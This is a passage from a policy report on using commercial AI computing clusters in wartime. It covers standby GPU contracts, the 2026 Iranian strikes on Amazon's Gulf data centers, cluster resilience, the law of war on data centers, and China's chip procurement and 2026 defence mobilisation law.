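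3. In a national mobilisation, they would stop training runs, after giving developers time to save their work.

Cloud companies would need to write these stages into their customers' contracts. An AI developer renting GPUs would then know at which stage it would lose them, and could ask for a lower price if it was likely to lose them first. This would be fairer than losing them without warning under a priority order.

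Reserving commercial GPUs looks cheaper than owning them if they would be used for only part of the year. Suppose companies promised 100,000 modern GPUs for a yearly fee of 10% of their rent, with the rent itself due only when the government used them. At a market price of $3 per GPU-hour, a full year's rent would be $2.6 billion and the fee about $260 million. Owning them would cost about $2 billion a year before electricity and staff, if the government spread Colossus 2's cost per chip over four years. On these assumptions, ownership becomes cheaper only if the machines are busy for more than eight months a year. The 10% fee is a guess, and companies might want much more for a promise to interrupt their best customers.

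Companies with AI clusters might not want a standby contract. Military charters are important business for some airlines, but leading AI companies have much larger customers than the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone is worth $15 billion a year. The promise of peacetime contracts might attract a smaller GPU rental company, but Google or Meta would probably need a better reason. Some companies would also want limits on how the military used their machines. A standby contract should settle this years before a war by stating whether the company keeps or gives up the right to refuse particular uses.

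The biggest weakness of such a reserve is that, without conversion, it could take over only unclassified work. A GPU has to process the secrets themselves, whereas an airliner can carry soldiers without its mechanics learning the war plan and return to civilian flights the next week. The reserve could still help indirectly, as the airliners did in 2021, by taking unclassified jobs off machines approved for classified work where the rules allow. This would free few chips, because most of the work on classified networks has to stay there.

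For secret work, companies would have to prepare some of the promised halls in advance. While ordinary customers used the machines, the companies could build the walls and access controls, keep enough cleared staff, and have assessors approve the design. With most of the building work finished, the 4.5 months estimated earlier for a cleared company with a conditional authorization might fall to about three. The fee for such a hall would have to cover the extra construction, the cleared staff and the drives that the company would never get back.

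## Keeping clusters running under attack and short of parts

An enemy attack or a burnt-out transformer can still stop a cluster that the Pentagon has reserved, cleared and filled with secret files. Before 2026, most writing about military attacks on data centers was speculation. During the war with Iran, drones and missiles hit several data centers, and the companies' notices show fairly well how these sites fail.

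### The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, the second day of the war, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone soon landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that one UAE site lost its grid connection and that firefighters then ordered the backup generators shut off.

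AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers separate enough that customers should still be able to work if one zone fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the UAE's three zones at once. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's notice of March 2, which lists failures in rented servers, file storage, databases and the console that customers use to control them. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that lost its own website, names the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial apps among those affected, but these apps soon came back.

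AWS first estimated that the damaged data centers would take at least a day to recover, according to 404 Media. By April 30 the estimate was several months, and 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports. Iran had struck Amazon in Bahrain again on April 1 and started a fire, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran claimed missile strikes on two Amazon sites there, and Bloomberg found damage at both in satellite pictures (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). Because the region was already offline, those strikes probably did more to delay repairs than to interrupt service.

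On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had taken AWS's advice to leave and have restarted elsewhere from backups or copies. AWS plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

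Reports that Iran damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai are doubtful. Iran claimed such an attack at the start of April, but Dubai officials told Reuters that no data center in the emirate had been affected (*After Amazon facility hit in Bahrain, Iran alleges attack on Oracle* (2026)). On April 4 the Dubai government confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, and called it a minor incident (Business Standard, *Debris from aerial interception hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City* (2026)). Oracle was still opening data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in October, though it was wary of revealing where (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)).

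No public evidence shows that the strikes on Amazon interrupted military work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the strikes by saying that Amazon supports the American military, and AWS declined to comment on that claim, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon uses AWS, but its rules normally keep its data in the United States or on its own premises abroad, so it is unlikely to have kept anything important at these sites. Gulf armies may have used them. The damage to civilian banking and shopping is much better documented.

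### Power, cooling and links

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 150 megawatts. The figure of 150,000 megawatts in an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point is an error. A typical diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running the cluster on diesel would take 900,000 litres a day, or about 25 road tankers. A site the size of Colossus 2, at 1.2 gigawatts, would need about 200 tankers a day. Diesel generators can cover a blackout of hours or days, but few owners could keep them fuelled through a long war. Colossus 2 has gas turbines instead, so it depends on a pipeline.

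Loss of cooling stops the chips even sooner. Suppose the cooling loop of a 120-kilowatt rack holds 100 litres of water. If the equipment outside the building stops removing heat while the chips keep working, the water warms by about 17°C a minute. Within a few minutes the chips have to slow down and then switch off. A small drone that wrecks the rooftop coolers can therefore shut down a hall without damaging the GPUs.

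Outside fibre links matter most for inference, because users reach the service through them. A training run whose data is already on site can continue for weeks with every outside cable cut. Undersea cables are particularly slow to repair. Repairs took 49 days after a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan, according to *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025).

### Why a training run is more fragile

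In most other ways, training breaks more easily. One failed server stops the whole run, and engineers have to restart it from the last time they saved its progress. The average share of time lost is roughly:

share lost = (half the time between saves + restart time) ÷ average time between failures

If a cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight, and each server fails once every five years on average, a server fails about every three and a half hours. A training run using the whole cluster that saves its progress every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart loses half an hour per failure on average, or 14% of its time. If heat, unstable power and worn parts made failures three times as common, the run would lose 43% of its time. Saving more often would help, but each save also takes time.

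When servers run separate inference jobs, a failed server stops only its own work. If a repair takes a day, about seven of the 12,500 servers are out at any moment. Even at three times the failure rate, about 20 would be out, reducing output by less than 0.2%.

If a bomb destroys one of ten identical halls, an inference service loses a tenth of its capacity, but a training run across all ten stops. The run can restart on the other nine only if the network between them still works and the latest save wasn't in the destroyed hall. Operators can protect the save by quickly copying it to another site, since sending ten terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes less than 15 minutes.

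### One large site or ten small ones

Suppose an enemy has five missiles, each with a one-in-five chance of getting through and knocking out its target. If all 100,000 GPUs are at one site, the site has only a 33% chance of surviving all five missiles, so on average 33,000 GPUs survive. If the GPUs are split evenly among ten sites and the enemy fires one missile at each of five sites, it knocks out one site on average, leaving 90,000 GPUs. A single site is easier to defend, but even if air defences halved each missile's chance of getting through, it would survive only 59% of the time.

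The example assumes that one hit stops a whole site. That is realistic if the halls share a substation, but much too pessimistic if each has its own power and cooling. The example also assumes that the enemy can't easily strike every site. AWS had spread its UAE region over three zones and still lost most of it, because the drones could reach them all. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time.

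Dispersal also slows training, because the links between distant sites carry far less data than those inside a cluster. For secret work, each site needs its own guards, cleared staff and accreditation. A sensible compromise is to spread out inference, which includes most of the urgent military jobs, and keep large training runs at one or two sites, with copies of their progress stored elsewhere. But companies are concentrating computing at large sites. The Modern War Institute lists planned American campuses of 7.2 and 11 gigawatts.

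The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, but is now likely to spread most of it across the country, according to sources quoted in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are considering underground halls, interceptors, jamming equipment and extra backup power, and might put military data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned. The first gigawatt is under construction near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

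Clusters in the United States are much farther from most enemies' missiles, but they can still be sabotaged. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and attacked air bases far behind the front. Rough thinks a similar attack on a data center is easy to imagine. Hackers can do damage from anywhere. Rough writes that in 2024 Ukrainian hackers reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center whose customers included the aerospace industry and the military.

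### When a data center becomes a lawful target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for objects to qualify. They must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or disabling them must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

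"Use" means what the building does now, and "purpose" means what its owner or the military intends it to do later. A contract between the company and an army is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. On Just Security's reading of the rules, common cases would come out roughly like this:

| Situation | Likely status of the building |
|---|---|
| The owner has Pentagon contracts, but this site serves only civilians | Civilian |
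| The site once trained a military model and no longer does military work | Civilian |
| The site now processes intercepts or runs a targeting system | Military objective |
| A hall stands ready for military use under a standby contract | Unclear; it may qualify by its purpose |
| The attacker has serious doubts about what the site does | The attacker must treat it as civilian |

A data hall promised to the military as standby capacity might become a lawful target before it runs any military jobs, which should worry anyone designing a compute reserve.

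Iranian state television said the Amazon strikes were meant to find out what role the sites played in supporting the enemy's military. An attacker has to establish that beforehand. Unless Iran had evidence it has never published, the strikes were probably unlawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) goes further and calls them likely war crimes. It also reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, but says too little is known to judge those attacks. Iran later declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, ignoring the rule that each building must qualify as a target individually.

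Lawyers disagree most about buildings that military and civilian customers share. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker doesn't have to count the civilian servers inside when judging whether the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that the building can be a target, but says the attacker must count those servers and try to spare them. Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data center is generally unlawful, because a missile can't hit only the military servers and because hospitals and water systems may depend on the rest. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all.

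Moffet and Travers's point about missiles is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that once an object meets the definition, all of it becomes a target. Their point about hospitals is stronger, because both the American and the Red Cross readings require an attacker to weigh foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, including those that result from lost services.

The American reading could be used against American cloud companies. If the Pentagon drew up target lists in one hall of a shared building, an enemy could apply the same reading and disregard harm to the other tenants' machines. Moffet and Travers say that states have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing. A planner who accepts that should convert a detached building rather than one hall of a larger one, even if the hall would be ready sooner.

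### What Ukraine gained and risked by moving its data abroad

The other way to protect a data center is to put it far from the fighting. By mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies had moved more than ten petabytes of data to Western clouds, as Kaluderovic recounts. A missile that destroyed a government building in Kyiv would no longer destroy its records. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, Ukraine also moved intelligence and targeting data, and kept operating with little disruption.

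The move protected the machines' power supply as well as the machines themselves, because Russia isn't bombing western Europe's grid. Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half the prewar total, and a cluster inside the country would compete with homes and hospitals for what remains.

But users near the front must reach that data center over links that Russia can jam. If jamming cuts a drone unit's connection to a tenth of a megabit per second, a 50-megabyte recognition model that normally downloads in under a minute takes more than an hour. A 5-kilobyte message with a target's coordinates still gets through in less than half a second. If the connection fails completely, the unit can use only what is already stored on its own machines.

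Much of this traffic goes through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. Its satellites are hard to jam, though its ground terminals are more vulnerable. Kaluderovic calls Starlink a single point of failure and predicts that Ukraine's current way of commanding its forces would collapse within days without it. Ukrainian units have improvised before, so the prediction may be wrong, but no other network could carry the same load.

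A foreign supplier can also withdraw its service. In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Russia has avoided both problems by keeping its military computing in Russia and connecting it by fibre-optic lines, but the technology there is worse and Ukrainian drones can reach the buildings.

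### Getting replacements

Even a cluster that no one attacks needs a steady supply of GPUs, memory, drives, pumps and electrical parts. A war over Taiwan would cut off the most important of these, the chips TSMC makes there. TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, but building enough new factories to replace Taiwan's output would take years.

A GPU is useless without the stacks of very fast memory beside it. Most of that memory comes from South Korea, and a nearby war could disrupt the country's shipping. Memory was scarce in 2026 even without such a war, so a government that placed a priority order for GPUs might find that the GPU maker was waiting for memory.

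Large transformers, which lower grid voltage to a level a site can use, are slow to replace as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts delivery time at more than two years in one passage and more than four in another, perhaps because larger units take longer. It says that only two American plants can make the large ones and that China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel. A saboteur who destroyed a site's main transformers might therefore keep it offline for longer than most wars last, unless the owner had spares. Transformers last for decades, so they suit a stockpile much better than GPUs do. The institute recommends a national reserve of key grid parts.

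In a Taiwan war, companies could also lose access to clusters that had not been bombed. American and Chinese companies have both built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Modern War Institute suggests that Beijing could press Malaysia to deny American firms access to their data centers there. An invading army might also try to capture new AI data centers in southern Taiwan intact.

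### A fleet that gets no new chips

If a fleet loses the same share of its GPUs every year and receives none, the number still working is:

GPUs left = starting number × (1 − yearly loss)^years

| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 85,700 | 77,400 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 72,900 | 59,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 51,200 | 32,800 |

The table starts with 100,000 GPUs. Its loss rates are assumed and count only machines that technicians cannot repair. If 10% broke each year and technicians repaired half of them with parts from the other half, the fleet would follow the 5% row. If an attack destroyed another tenth of the fleet in the second year, on top of ordinary wear, the 10% row would fall to 65,600 GPUs after three years.

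These losses are manageable in a war of a year or two, and the end of growth would make a bigger difference. The world's AI compute has been tripling every year. A fleet that kept pace for three years would have 27 times its original compute, while one that lost 10% a year would have 73% of it. Military users would have to give up plans that assumed a steady supply of newer chips. But most other countries would lose the same supply, so the United States might not fall behind them.

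The armed forces would also be among the last to feel the shortage, because they could take replacements from commercial clusters. A military fleet of 100,000 GPUs that lost 10% in its first year would need 10,000 more, or a little over 2% of the chips at Colossus 2. The replacements have to match, since a rack built for Grace Blackwell cannot take an H100. A planner choosing a site to convert should therefore prefer one with a common type of chip, even if a site with a rarer type is slightly faster.

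## China's purchases of AI chips and its plans to mobilise civilian computing

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States but much broader legal power to take them from their owners. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how much computing its armed forces use. The best public clues are the purchase requests, or tenders, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. Some specify particular chips and their intended uses.

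### What the PLA has tried to buy

Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Many of the notices named Nvidia products, including the A100 and H100 chips and the slower versions Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. Costello traced 374 companies involved in the trade, some of them shell companies. The buyers included operational military units, cyber warfare units and defence institutions that the US government had already blacklisted. Over time, the buyers relied more on intermediaries and on firms that rent out computing.

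American export rules cover all four chips. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials have normally refused one. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the rules by opening a way to license sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory.

Two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, looked more closely at what the PLA wants to do with AI. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the past three years, extending CSET's earlier work on tenders from 2023 and 2024. Hundreds of the documents request advanced American-designed hardware. The examples they give include these:

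| Date | What the buyer requested | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that also has V100 or A100 GPUs | Computing for a PLA unit |
| March 2025 | A cyber training system that connects to DeepSeek and other models | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
| May 2025 | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models |
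| July 2025 | A server with H20s, a slower chip made for China | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | A system built on DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| No date given | A system built on DeepSeek | Commanding a group of unmanned vehicles |

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models anyone can download. Much of the work in the table resembles what the Pentagon does with language models. The order for 16 H100s is more specialised, since "electromagnetic and infrared characteristics" probably refers to how an aircraft or ship shows up on radar and heat-seeking sensors.

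McFaul and Bresnick suggest that the H20 server could help model weapons. It would be a bad choice for most physics simulation, because an H20 delivers only about 1 teraflop in FP64, even less than Nvidia's B300. It would be much better at running a language model or a neural network that imitates a simulation.

The third study, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, reviewed university and research institute contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, argues that universities use their academic status to justify imports and hide their links to the armed forces.

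The review's published examples show little military use. One buyer wanted four A100s for a communications management platform. Another, Shanghai Maritime University, wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university is linked to the military because it has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. The contract for its chips had not yet been awarded. The review is good evidence that restricted chips still reach Chinese buyers, but weak evidence that they reach the PLA.

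### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has responded to findings like these by saying that the numbers are tiny and that China has enough domestic chips for its armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns.

The 56 chips that C4ADS found in tenders come to less than one in 10,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But counting chips in tenders can't establish how many the PLA has. A tender proves that a buyer publicly sought chips, but not that it found a supplier, received the chips or used them for the stated purpose. The true number could be lower than the published requests imply if some went unfilled, or much higher because secret purchases don't appear in the records.

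Small orders can also be enough for important work. On the assumptions used earlier for American targeting, about 12 GPUs could process the reports behind a thousand proposed targets a day. The laboratory mentioned above requested 16 H100s, which is far too few to train a leading model but a useful number for a unit that wants to run one.

Huang's argument about domestic chips has more support. Many of the documents McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require Chinese technology, and Beijing has told Chinese AI companies to limit their use of foreign chips. The AI company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. However, Costello found that suppliers often hid American accelerators in servers described as domestic, so a record that specifies a Chinese server doesn't prove the chips inside are Chinese. The PLA was also still asking for Nvidia products by name years after the controls began.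 Some buyers evidently thought American chips were worth the trouble of getting, perhaps because their software already ran on them.

The orders may also be small because the PLA relies on civilian clusters for its most demanding computing. It clearly does so indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to install models from the commercial companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Training those models took far more computing than running them for a single military unit, and the companies had already paid for it. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so such chips in a civilian data center can help the PLA even if it never uses them directly.

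Evidence of the military using civilian clusters directly is harder to find. Several of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed asked for cloud computing, but most were for chips to install on the buyer's own premises. The request for 10 million core-hours was small. A core is one of the many processing units inside an ordinary processor, and 18 processors with 64 cores each would supply that much in a year. Costello found that military buyers increasingly use computing rental firms, which suggests that the military uses civilian clusters more than these tenders show.

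Secrecy could explain the preference for small purchases at least as well as low demand does. A Chinese unit that wants to translate intercepted messages presumably faces the same problem as the NSA, because the chips must process secret material in readable form. The easy solution is to keep a server in a locked room on the base.

Nvidia is probably right that the PLA could do most of its present work without buying many American chips. Export controls still affect the PLA, mainly through the civilian companies that train the models and own the large clusters. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing those companies would slow the PLA too. This seems right for future models, but controls can't take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded. The controls also limit how much computing the Chinese state could take over in a war.

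### Registers, commissions and duties

China has a permanent system for taking over civilian resources in a war. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the system coordinates economic development with expected wartime needs and lets officials requisition public and private property in a crisis. Ships and trucks are the traditional examples.

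Mobilisation commissions run the system at national, provincial and lower levels. They bring together civilian officials and military officers under Communist Party leadership. The armed forces state what they need, the commissions coordinate, and local governments find the resources. Between late 2022 and 2023, provinces, cities and counties opened mobilisation offices, many in the old civil air defence offices, according to HK01's *大修《國防動員法》提昇新質戰鬥力 理順軍地權責強化平戰轉換*.

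Shortly before the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, set up a mobilisation department. Lianhe Zaobao's *修订版国防动员法生效前 中国发改委设国动司* cites a Hong Kong newspaper's explanation that the military mobilises people while the commission handles resources. This could matter for computing because the commission also helps decide where China builds its data centres.

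In peacetime, officials survey each area for resources that might be useful and write plans for using them. Shen Ming-shih, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, said in an interview carried by HK01 that the crucial thing is to know what the resources are and where to find them. His examples included civilian drones and their operators, cargo ferries, and factories that can make particular chips. If a similar register of GPUs recorded the type of chip, the owner, the power supply and the usual workload, a planner could answer many of the first questions about a cluster without calling the company.

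### The mobilisation law of 2026

China's legislature adopted a revised National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) describes it as the first update since the original law of 2010. Some commentary still cites the draft that the legislature published in April, in which the articles are numbered slightly differently.

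In China Military Online's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, said China's old National Defence Mobilisation Law no longer suited the reorganised armed forces or modern warfare. The revised law defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, with a rapid switch from peace to war.

The table lists the articles most relevant to computing. The requirements in the first six rows come from the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), published by 党建网, a Communist Party website. The Article 60 row is based on Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), and the last two rows on United Daily News's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*. The right-hand column is inference from the wording.

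| Article | What it provides | How officials might apply it to computing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A data service for mobilisation, with power to collect closely related data | Records of clusters and their free capacity |
| 8 | Use of advanced technology, and mobilisation forces in "emerging fields" | AI companies, if later rules include them |
| 26 | Regular surveys of useful resources, which the people and companies surveyed must answer truthfully and on time | A register of GPUs |
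| 28 and 29 | Defence requirements in the design of listed construction projects and products | Secure halls in new data centers, if the list includes them |
| 47 | Stockpiles of equipment, data and software at organisations with military production or repair tasks | Trained models and data held ready |
| 49 | Priority for those organisations from suppliers of energy, technology, data and software | Something like an American priority order |
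| 60 | Defence service by telecoms, cybersecurity and other companies | Work by cloud companies' engineers |
| 63 | Expropriation or requisition of civilian resources when reserves can't meet the need in time | Taking over GPUs and buildings |
| 73 | State control of telecoms, information networks and energy supply, among other sectors | Deciding who may use a cluster |

Neither Article 7 nor Article 8 names AI or computing power, so Datenna, which sells data on Chinese companies, is wrong that Article 8 brings AI "explicitly" into the system. HK01 notes that officials haven't yet defined the emerging fields, so whether they include AI will depend on later rules. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) says only that China could use the law to mobilise its civilian AI and drone companies.

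Hoffman goes further in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, arguing that China's legal system already treats a leading Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset to mobilise. This is hard to dispute as a description of what the state could do, since the duties to supply technology, data and software are broad enough to cover a model. But her article cites no order to Moonshot and no plan that names the model. Hoffman also documents that the PLA's newspaper has written about integrating civilian technology and infrastructure directly into combat systems. This shows that military writers are interested in the idea, but not that anyone has arranged it for a particular cluster.

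Datenna's list of sectors that owe defence service includes telecoms but not cloud computing. However, Chinese regulators license data centers and cloud services as a kind of telecoms business, so the duty could well apply to Alibaba's cloud as well as the state-owned telephone companies. The April draft would also require companies with these duties to form specialist teams in peacetime and hold exercises.

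### Taking a cluster under Chinese law

The April draft, which NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026) reproduces, sets out the procedure for taking civilian property in some detail. The final wording differs in places, but a requisition of a cluster would go roughly like this:

1. The legislature's standing committee decides on full or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to the committee at the same time.
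2. A military unit asks for the computing it needs. It doesn't seize the cluster itself.
3. A government at county level or above carries out the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt.
4. If the cluster needs changes for military use, the government organises them with the military. Whoever does the work must follow the military's plan and deliver on time.
5. After the war, the government restores the property to its original use and returns it. It compensates the owner for direct losses and for anything it can't repair.

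The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that people or organisations own or use, which covers servers and data centers. It exempts homes, nurseries and care homes, but not data centers. A company that refuses, or obstructs the changes, gets a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the government can force it to comply and fine it.

The legislature made the final version tougher by adding expropriation, which generally means that the state keeps what it takes. It also removed an earlier promise that the state would pay for converting requisitioned property, according to Kwiatkowski's *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. This could be expensive for a cluster's owner, since conversion might require new walls, network equipment and drives that can never go back to ordinary customers. The law now promises "fair and reasonable" compensation,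 but it is unclear how much of the conversion cost that would cover.

Kwiatkowski also points out that foreign companies get no exemption and argues that Chinese courts wouldn't help them. An American company with servers in China should assume it would lose them if China and the United States went to war.

The power to compel people to work may be as useful as the power over machines. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 are liable for defence service, with some exceptions, and the draft waives the age limits for people with special technical skills. A Chinese official could therefore order engineers to keep a cluster running, whereas an American priority order applies to a company, whose engineers can resign.

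These powers give the state a right to the chips but do not by themselves provide a working military cluster. A county government that requisitioned 10,000 GPUs would still need the passwords, the software and staff who could run the cooling system. Several governments might also claim the same cluster, since it could be in one city and serve users in other provinces. The law leaves the commissions to resolve such conflicts.

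### A national computing network with idle sites

China is also trying to link its data centres into a national network, mainly for economic reasons. Most demand for computing comes from the rich cities on the coast, while land and electricity are cheaper inland. In 2022 the government approved a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which set up eight regional hubs and ten groups of data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger belongs to one of those groups.

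The longer-term aim is for customers to buy computing from the network much as they buy electricity. A customer would submit a job and say how much computing it needs and how soon. Scheduling software would look for a site with suitable idle chips, send the data there, run the job and return the results. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the industry ministry was working on such a service with the state telecoms companies, and that officials wanted common standards for connecting public computing across the country by 2028.

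The scheduler could be useful in wartime because it would already track which chips were free. Planners might be able to move military jobs to the front of the queue just by changing its settings. If missiles destroyed one site, the software could send its inference jobs to others. An American planner would have to arrange this with several competing companies.

One serious problem with the network is that its sites use different chips, and software written for Nvidia's doesn't run unchanged on Huawei's. Chinese companies often adapt popular language models to run on both. But an unusual military program might take weeks or months to adapt, and until then it couldn't use half the network's free chips.

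Distance is another limit. Horinger is about 1,400 kilometres from Shanghai, so a signal in a fibre-optic cable needs at least 14 milliseconds to get there and back. Indirect cable routes and equipment along the way add to the delay. Reuters reported that the programme aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds and that remote western sites were still missing the target. The delay would still be too short for an analyst waiting for a translation to notice.

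For training, the delay matters less than how much data the links can carry. Suppose engineers split the training of a model with 500 billion parameters between two distant sites. If the sites exchange a 16-bit correction for every parameter at each step, they send a terabyte each way, which takes 20 seconds on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If the calculation takes five seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can reduce the traffic by exchanging corrections less often, but that can make the training less effective. Ten linked sites with 10,000 GPUs each are therefore a poor substitute for one large cluster for training, though a good one for inference.

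The best-known problem is that many sites are idle. Local governments rushed to build data centers without enough customers, and Reuters put typical use at 20 to 30% of capacity. The unused capacity is a commercial waste, but it might serve as a reserve for a state preparing for war. American clusters run close to full, so they have no comparable reserve.

The value of idle sites as a military reserve depends on why they are idle. A site with decent chips might lack customers only because it is poorly located, and it would suit the military well enough. But many sites probably have old chips, weak links between servers or too few engineers, which would put off military users too. The 20 to 30% figure also covers data centers in general. China's leading AI companies complain that they have too few good chips, so their clusters are unlikely to be idle. Multiplying China's total compute by the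 idle share would therefore greatly overestimate what the PLA could borrow.

The network's military role is mostly inferred. The state runs the programme, the planning agency behind it now has a mobilisation department, and the mobilisation law would let officials take control of the sites, but none of this is evidence that the PLA has reserved capacity on the network or runs jobs there. The tenders are better, though limited, evidence of military demand. They show units buying their own servers and occasionally renting computing time from a supplier.

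### China and the United States compared

China has stronger legal powers to take over computing clusters than the United States. It has a standing law for requisitioning and converting property, companies must report what they have, and courts are unlikely to suspend an order. The United States has no general law for seizing a cluster, and its main law for priority orders is due to expire on December 11. This difference would matter most if an owner refused to cooperate. When companies are willing, as most American cloud companies are for a good price, the government can get the same GPUs more easily through an ordinary contract.

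The United States has better chips than China and many more of them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.7 million if the median estimate for smuggled chips is included. Five American companies owned about 14 million. Chinese-made chips also use more electricity for the same work.

This gap matters much more for training leading models than for most military work. A tenth of China's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be 170,000, more than the 100,000 GPUs needed to run an AI agent around the clock for each of two million people. If Chinese officials can move a tenth of the country's compute to military work, the PLA won't run short of chips for translation, targeting or paperwork. It would fall behind if the war depended on having the newest model. Export controls probably do more to keep China behind in developing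 such models than to deny the PLA particular chips.

Neither China nor the United States has shown that it can convert a large commercial AI cluster to secret work at short notice. The United States has more relevant experience. Its cloud companies already run cloud regions for secret work, commercial models work on classified networks, and the military used such models in the war with Iran. The US government has also called up civilian airliners in real emergencies.

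China hasn't declared a national mobilisation since it passed the original law in 2010. The Institute for the Study of War notes that the PLA has practised with civilian ships, which gives planners some idea of how long it takes to load a ferry with armoured vehicles. There is no public record of a comparable exercise with a data center. Without one, planners can only guess how long a conversion would take. The law would do little to speed up the building work, which includes walling off a hall and replacing its network connections.

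## Comparing compute with the factories of earlier wars

Before 1939 American car makers produced no military equipment. By July 1942 about 95% of the industry was working on defence, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history of industrial conversion for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Companies had to refit car plants, order thousands of new machine tools and often build new factories. Switching a GPU to a different task means loading different software, so AI clusters ought to be able to convert to wartime use in days, whereas the car industry took about two years.

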